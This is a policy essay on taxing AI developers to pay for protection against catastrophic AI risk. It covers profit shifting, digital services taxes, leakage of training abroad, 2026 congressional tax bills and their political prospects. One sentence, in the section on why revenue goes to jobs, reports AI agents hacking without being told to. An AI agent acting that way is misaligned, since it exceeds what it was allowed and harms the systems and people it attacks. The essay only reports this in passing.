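A company can often cut its tax bill by shifting profits to another country on paper. It might transfer the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay that subsidiary to use them, so that the profit appears there. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* cites estimates that profit shifting costs governments between $100 billion and $240 billion a year. The researchers and data centres stay where they are, so the risk doesn't change, but the government loses the tax that would have paid for protection.

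A levy on sales avoids most of this problem, because a company can't easily claim that its customers live elsewhere. Britain's digital services tax, which applies to social media platforms, search engines and online marketplaces, raised £900 million in 2025, nine times the initial funding of the country's AI Security Institute. CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026), a briefing from a technology lobby group that opposes these taxes, puts the 2025 total for Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria at about $3.6 billion.

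These taxes have run into a different obstacle, opposition from the United States, because most of the companies paying them are American. Canada dropped its 3 per cent tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A year later, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). It isn't clear that a president could carry out this threat quickly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court had struck down Trump's earlier tariffs on almost every country, and the law he then used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days.

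Few governments have followed Canada. Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria still had digital services taxes in force in April 2026, according to the Tax Foundation. Turkey has cut its rate from 7.5 to 5 per cent and will cut it to 2.5 per cent in 2027. The French National Assembly has voted against doubling France's rate to 6 per cent. Belgium and Poland are considering new taxes.

A European levy on AI sales would probably provoke the same reaction, since American companies would pay most of it. Europe could answer that the levy applied equally to European and Chinese developers and paid for protection that Americans would share. That is a stronger defence than Europe could offer for a general revenue tax, but it might not persuade a government that objects to its companies paying, whatever the money is for. The United States could tax its own developers without this problem.

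### Founders who move house

California provides the best recent evidence on whether rich people leave to avoid a tax. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 per cent tax on the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, with most of the money going to health care. Voters rejected it in November 2026, with 52 per cent against, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets.

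Some billionaires reportedly left the state before the vote. A health workers' union had filed the proposal in October 2025, more than two months before the residency date. Fortune (2026) counted six of the state's 214 billionaires who had reportedly left in time, including the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Those six would have owed about $27 billion, roughly a quarter of the $100 billion that supporters expected. However, ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg promised to stay for eight years.

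Economists disagree about how much these departures would have cost. Jaros and Rauh (2026), in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, estimate that confirmed departures had removed 28.6 per cent of the wealth the state could tax, and that the tax would have raised only about $30 billion. After subtracting the income tax that the people who left would no longer pay, they estimate a net loss to California of $38.9 billion.

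The result depends on how long people stay away. Suppose California loses $2 billion of income tax a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a permanent loss is worth $67 billion today, more than twice what the tax would raise. If the billionaires who left return after ten years, or new ones replace them, the loss is worth only $17 billion and the state comes out $13 billion ahead. The economists Jasper Boll, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman argue that a one-off tax shouldn't cause permanent departures. *Billionaires fleeing California* (Lin, 2026) reports their calculation that even if every billionaire left for good, the lost income tax would take about 25 years to match the $100 billion. Saez advised on the measure without pay, so neither side is entirely detached. Lin also notes that people who announce a move may not escape the tax, and that economists who helped design it think Brin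 was probably still a Californian resident on the crucial date.

For a protection levy, the episode mainly shows that revenue from a tax on a few very rich people is unreliable, because six departures could remove a quarter of it. It is weak evidence that a tax would move dangerous work elsewhere, because the laboratory and its computers stay behind when a founder moves house. A levy on the company's training runs or sales would raise the same amount wherever its founders lived.

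### Dangerous work that moves

It is much worse if the dangerous work itself leaves. When an ordinary factory moves abroad to avoid a tax, the country it leaves loses jobs and revenue, but it also gets rid of the factory's pollution. But if a developer moves its most dangerous training from California to another continent, Californians face the same existential risk as before, and their government loses both the money for protection and the power to inspect the laboratory.

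Climate economists call this problem leakage, because some of the emissions that a carbon tax prevents at home reappear in other countries. With AI, a small amount of leakage could cancel the benefit of a levy. Suppose developers carry out 20 equally risky training runs each year, and a levy persuades them to halve the risk of each run that stays. Runs that leave become three times as risky as they were before the levy, because nobody supervises them. If four of the 20 runs left, the total risk would be the same as without the levy.

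| Runs that leave | Total risk compared with no levy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 100% |
| 6 | 125% |

The levy still helps if two runs leave, achieves nothing if four leave, and does harm if more than four leave. A government could not detect this harm from its revenue. If it lost six of 20 runs, it would still collect 70 per cent of the revenue it expected and might think the levy was working well.

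How many companies would leave depends mostly on the size of the levy. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion, mainly to computing power, and a 1 per cent levy would cost it $810 million a year. No company would rebuild its data centres in another country to save that much, but many would move to escape an $82 billion charge on a single project. A tax high enough to change what companies build is therefore the most likely to drive them away, while a small levy that only raises money is unlikely to make many of them move.

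Data centres are hard to move once built. Loudoun County, Virginia, was able to lower taxes on its residents in 2025 partly because of the property tax it collects from data centres, according to Bunn and Muresiano. A developer that rents its computing power can switch countries more easily, and so can a researcher with a job offer abroad. Microeconomic Insights' *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* cites earlier research which found that the most productive inventors in rich countries respond strongly to top tax rates when choosing where to live.

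### Rivalry with China

An American levy wouldn't apply to training in China. If the levy slowed American developers, a Chinese company might build the most powerful systems first, and the delay would not have protected anyone.

How serious this is depends on the size of the American lead. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft paper, models teams that compete to build powerful AI and may spend too little on safety as a result. In the model, a team that is far enough ahead can be as careful as society would want and still win. Suppose careful testing takes five months and a levy delays the leading developer by one month. A developer with an eight-month lead would still have time for the tests, but one with a five-month lead would have to choose between testing properly and staying in front.

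Slowing the leader may also slow its rivals, because they learn from it. A levy also doesn't have to cause delay. If the government spent the money on better tests and on protecting models from theft, the leader might finish its checks sooner and keep its lead longer. The China argument is strongest against a tax large enough to stop American projects that Chinese companies would then carry out less carefully.

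A government could reduce the disadvantage by charging the levy where AI is sold instead of where it is trained. A Chinese developer with American customers would then pay the same as an American one, and neither would gain by moving its laboratory. The European Union already makes foreign companies register and pay VAT on digital services in the customer's country. Enache reports that revenue from these rules grew from €3 billion in 2015 to more than €33 billion in 2024, so governments can collect taxes from foreign sellers. The government could also charge a higher rate on models whose developers hadn't passed independent safety tests, wherever they trained them.

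A charge on sales, like a tax on tokens, does not cover an army that trains a model for its own use or a company that gives its model away.

Governments could also reach foreign developers by taxing the most advanced chips, which only a few companies make. If the countries where those companies operate taxed each chip as it left the manufacturer, a developer would pay the same whether it installed the chip in Texas or Shanghai. The tax would still treat dangerous and harmless uses alike. It would also give China another reason to make its own chips, and once it could, only developers elsewhere would pay the tax. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so the tax would affect only the chips that companies are still allowed to sell there.

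### A minimum that countries agree on

Countries that compete for the same companies each have a reason to keep taxes low, and an agreed minimum tax can remove that reason. According to Windfall Trust, more than 140 countries, including the United States and China, once committed to a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals. The plan still works if some countries don't cooperate. If a company books $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, it pays $500 million there, and other countries may collect the missing $1 billion. The company saves nothing by moving its profits, so the low-tax country might as well collect the full amount itself.

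Windfall Trust reports that the minimum tax will go ahead without applying to American multinationals, which leaves out the best-known AI developers. A related plan, to let countries tax some of the profit that large companies earn from their citizens, has stalled because of American objections. Windfall Trust would like governments to raise the minimum for the most profitable companies, perhaps to 25 per cent, and thinks this could bring in at least $400 billion a year. It accepts that tax experts will be deeply sceptical and presents the idea as a long-term strategy. Even a 25 per cent minimum would collect nothing from a developer that makes a loss.

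A minimum charge on dangerous training runs would suit existential risk better. If one country failed to charge a developer, the countries where it sold its products could collect the difference. The agreement might also need far fewer members than a general tax treaty, because only a few countries have companies that can build the most powerful systems. But the United States and China would both have to join, and each would want proof that the other was reporting all its training runs, since a country can hide a military project more easily than a multinational can hide its profits.

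## Could such a tax be passed?

American politicians proposed several taxes on AI in 2026, but none would reserve money for preventing a catastrophe. Most would fund jobs, training or cash payments.

### The proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Tax | Use of the money | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | 50% of the shares of large AI companies, once | Cash payments, health care, education, housing | In a Senate committee since June |
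| Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more | Public jobs | In two House committees since August |
| Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | Worker programmes, unemployment benefits | Introduced in the Senate in September |
| Ron Wyden's data centre tax | A low single-digit percentage of data centres' receipts | Help for displaced workers | Draft published in October |
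| Elizabeth Warren's energy tax | A charge on the energy that data centres use | Health care, education, jobs | Outlined in an article in May |
| Virginia's electricity tax | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour used by data centres, up to $600 million a year | The state budget | Agreed by legislative leaders |

The bills in Congress will lapse in early January 2027, when a new Congress begins, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

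Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, has made the largest proposal. Every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would hand over half its shares to a sovereign wealth fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, about 85 times the $82 billion tax in the running example. A yearly payout of 5 per cent would come to $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. One per cent of that payout would provide $3.5 billion a year for protective work, but according to the bill summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the money would go to direct payments and to raising living standards instead.

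The bill could still affect safety through the public's voting shares. A seven-member commission, with one seat for an expert in AI safety, would control them. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and with half the votes, the commission could block a training run it considered dangerous without waiting for Congress to define a dangerous run. But it would also have to look after workers, competition, the environment and the fund's finances. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that a government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns.

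Casar's bill starts with low rates and increases them as unemployment rises. All the revenue would go into a trust fund for public jobs, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA. On OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in August, the 3 per cent rate would raise about $3.15 billion a year, three times as much as the 1 per cent levy in the earlier example. The bill would also authorise $20 million a year for statistics on how AI affects work, twice the maximum that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was due to receive for testing advanced models in fiscal 2026.

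Linking the tax rate to unemployment raises more money to address unemployment as it gets worse. It would be hard to link a protection levy to the risk of extinction in the same way, because no monthly statistic measures that risk.

Kelly's fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and pay it back over time. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) quotes the bill's aim of "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence". An official might read those words broadly enough to cover safety testing, but the programmes Roll Call describes are for job training, small businesses and unemployment benefits. Neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had a co-sponsor in late September.

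The data centre tax is especially important because Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that writes tax law. The tax would also cover developers that keep a dangerous model for their own use, which token taxes miss. In *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), the committee's Democratic staff suggest estimating the largest operators' receipts as their costs plus a profit markup. With a markup of 10 per cent and a tax of 2 per cent, a company that spends $1 billion a year on a data centre used only to train its own models would owe $22 million, even if it sold nothing.

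The white paper included a request for public input on how to spend the revenue, and gave Wyden's view that people harmed by AI's economic effects should be a priority. By October, the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) was more definite, describing the tax as a way to fund help for workers.

In an article for TIME, which her office (2026) republished as *Warren for TIME*, Sen. Elizabeth Warren calls for regulation to prevent AI's "worst-case harms", such as cyberattacks. She also proposes taxing data centres' energy, but would spend the money, together with revenue from a wealth tax and higher corporate taxes, on health care, education and employment rather than on safety.

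Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed both parts of a protection levy, but in separate bills. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes one bill that would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment, and another that would limit a tax break for data centres. The revenue from the second bill would pay for retraining workers, not for testing models. Under the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, officials could also spend the money only as far as Congress approves in its regular spending bills, a weakness the Nuclear Waste Fund shared.

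Virginia's data centre tax shows how an AI tax can shrink during bargaining. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* describes an earlier plan to charge data centres for their diesel generators, which would have raised almost $1.8 billion over two years. The later agreement, as Particle News reports in *Virginia Democrats strike deal to temporarily tax data center power*, would raise at most $1.2 billion over two years and then end. A data centre that steadily used 100 megawatts would owe about $9.6 million a year. The agreement also keeps a sales-tax exemption for data centres worth nearly $2 billion a year, far more than the industry would lose to the tax.

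### Why the money goes to jobs

A levy would immediately cost a few companies money, so they have good reason to fight it. If a $20 million lobbying campaign had a one-in-ten chance of sparing Anthropic a year of the 1 per cent levy, which would be about $810 million, the campaign would be worth $81 million to the company. The 1 per cent levy on both companies in the earlier example would raise about $3 a year per American, so hardly any voter has a reason to campaign for it.

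A jobs tax has the same opponents but better-organised supporters. Rep. Greg Casar's office, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), lists endorsements from two large unions, which represent teachers and public employees. Their members might get some of the jobs that the tax pays for. The people a safety institute saves can't organise to support it in the same way, because nobody can identify them.

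Success in preventing a catastrophe is hard to see. Suppose protective work lowers the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent a year. Over a four-year presidential term, it has about a 0.04 per cent chance of preventing extinction. Voters would pay for the work in every term, but it would change the outcome in only about four of 10,000 terms, and even then they probably wouldn't know.

Voters don't seem to reward prevention even when the danger is familiar. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though they estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. A politician who wants votes therefore does better by helping after a flood than by preventing one, but no relief would be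 possible after an extinction.

Another explanation, from the libertarian Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI*, is that setbacks for strict AI laws in Colorado and California may have encouraged Democrats to tax AI companies and spend the money on workers instead of restricting AI models. That may help explain Kelly's plan, but Warner's testing bill shows that some Democrats still want direct rules.

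Governments sometimes pay for prevention after a disaster has made the danger obvious. Congress created the oil spill fund in 1986 but didn't let officials use it until 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska. A serious AI accident that humanity survived could have a similar effect. Roll Call reported in September that public discussion of AI safety had grown after warnings from the industry and reports of AI agents hacking without being told to. But after an accident, lawmakers tend to concentrate on preventing the same accident again.

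### What the companies want

The leaders of the two largest AI developers have publicly supported sharing AI's profits, mainly to address inequality and unemployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that extreme inequality from AI would justify a stronger tax policy. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning to billionaires that if they don't support a good version of a tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

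*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amodei has also suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, which the government would redistribute. At its October revenue, Anthropic would owe about $2.4 billion a year. That is well over twice what a 1 per cent levy on both companies would have raised in August, so developers should be able to afford the 1 per cent levy.

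OpenAI prefers public ownership. Its April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. The Sanders bill summary quotes this proposal and a similar suggestion from Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake, which is much less than agreeing to hand over half of OpenAI's shares. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered Osmonbekov's questions about whether it supported the bills.

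Companies may find it easier to support sharing a fortune than paying for the risk they create. A public wealth fund pays out large sums only if AI makes large profits, whereas a corrective tax charges a developer before it knows whether a project will succeed. Admitting that a particular training run might kill everyone would also invite lawsuits and demands to stop it. This can't fully explain Anthropic's position, because Amodei often speaks about catastrophic risks. The companies' statements help a protection levy a little, because they make it harder for developers to argue that they could not bear any tax, but they don't commit the companies to paying for protection.

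### Voters and campaign money

Polls show broad support for taxing AI companies. Ramzanali cites an October survey in which 64 per cent of voters in presidential battleground states favoured new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June survey of working-class voters, 69 per cent favoured taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to support workers.

Campaign groups published both surveys, and people often support a tax in a poll before they have heard the arguments against it. Critics of Wyden's plan already call it a national internet tax that nearly every American could end up paying, as Schmad (2026) reports in *Top Senate Dem’s new tax idea gets torched*. Californians' rejection of the billionaire tax also shows that voters can turn down a particular tax even when taxing the group it targets is a popular idea.

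The questions were about taxing AI in general or helping workers, so they don't measure support for a protection levy either. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 73 per cent of the working-class voters in the June survey worried that AI would lead to job losses. A tax to protect jobs would address that worry directly, but with a tax to prevent extinction, voters would be paying for something most of them may rarely think about.

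Campaign groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation had plenty of money for the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

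The AI industry's campaign spending seems to have had little effect. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, argues that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well. It adds that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The new majority therefore has more freedom to tax AI companies, but it can't claim that voters elected it to do so.

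### Getting a tax through Congress

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise keep debate going indefinitely. A procedure called budget reconciliation limits debate, so a tax can pass with a simple majority. First, both houses agree on a budget plan that instructs committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts. The committees then write the changes, and both houses vote on the resulting bill. In 2022 Congress used this procedure to revive the Superfund oil tax.

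Reconciliation would suit some parts of a protection levy better than others. Senators can object to any provision that doesn't affect the budget, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. A tax on AI revenue and a grant for vaccine research should both survive such an objection, but a rule that developers must test their models before release probably would not.

A lower tax rate for models that pass independent tests might survive, because it changes how much companies owe. The 2022 law similarly gave larger tax credits to clean-energy projects that paid their workers standard local wages. A corrective tax high enough to stop dangerous projects would be more vulnerable. If official forecasters expected companies to abandon the projects, they would also expect little revenue, and opponents could argue that the tax was really a ban.

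A majority in Congress is still not enough, because the president can veto a reconciliation bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Presidents have vetoed four reconciliation bills, and Congress overrode none of those vetoes.

President Trump would probably veto a large tax on AI. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that in November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month he had told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. A tax isn't the same as regulation, but his threats over digital services taxes suggest he has little enthusiasm for special taxes on American technology companies.

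Public ownership might have a slightly better chance than a tax paid in cash. Leddy notes that Trump called for a national sovereign wealth fund in a 2025 executive order, and that the administration has since taken stakes in steel and chip companies. But a president who likes to negotiate for shares might refuse to let Congress take half of every large AI company.

Republicans in Congress disagree about taxing AI. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that a tax would slow American developers and move the work elsewhere. Senator Josh Hawley, a frequent critic of AI companies, called the push to tax them "not bad". A few Republicans like Hawley could help a bill pass, but overriding a veto would take many more.

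Unless Trump agrees to a deal, the first realistic opportunity to pass a substantial federal tax will come after the next president takes office in January 2029. Kelly may run for president in 2028, so the AI Horizon Fund could become part of a campaign.

### A small fee, a corrective tax and an international levy

A small fee to fund a safety regulator has the best chance of passing. If large developers together paid $100 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in August. New York has already passed a law that charges developers for its new AI office, and the drug industry has accepted federal fees for decades. Many AI companies would also like one set of federal rules instead of different state laws, and might agree to pay for a regulator in return.

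A fee of this kind could be added to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft by the Republican representative Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The first part of the draft covers the governance of frontier AI. Because new safety rules wouldn't qualify for reconciliation, a bill that combined them with a fee would need 60 votes in the Senate. It would therefore need support from both parties, which would also make a veto less likely.

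A corrective tax on the scale of $82 billion for a single project has almost no chance of passing at present. The amount alone doesn't put it beyond discussion, since Sanders has proposed taking far more. But Sanders can promise every American about $1,000 a year, while a corrective tax that stopped a project would raise no money to hand out. Lawmakers would have to defend it entirely by pointing to a catastrophe that had not happened and whose probability experts dispute.

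An international levy is even less likely, at least under the current American government. A formal treaty would need the support of the president and two-thirds of the Senate, and China would have to agree. Several countries could instead pass similar laws without a treaty, but they would risk American retaliation if the levy fell mainly on American companies.

The best hope for substantial money in the next few years may be to fund protective work from a tax that politicians already want for other reasons. If Casar's tax raised $3.15 billion a year and Congress set aside 5 per cent of it, protective work would receive about $158 million, more than 15 times the American testing center's maximum funding for fiscal 2026. The set-aside would require only a small change to an existing bill. Wyden, whose draft already covers the largest data centres, is in line to lead the Senate's tax committee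 from January.

But unions and other supporters might resist giving up part of a fund meant for jobs. The tax could also lose support if AI destroys fewer jobs than people fear, even if the risk of a catastrophe keeps rising. Altman said in May that a "jobs apocalypse" looked less likely than before, and Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation told Roll Call that the most dire predictions "haven't really materialized".
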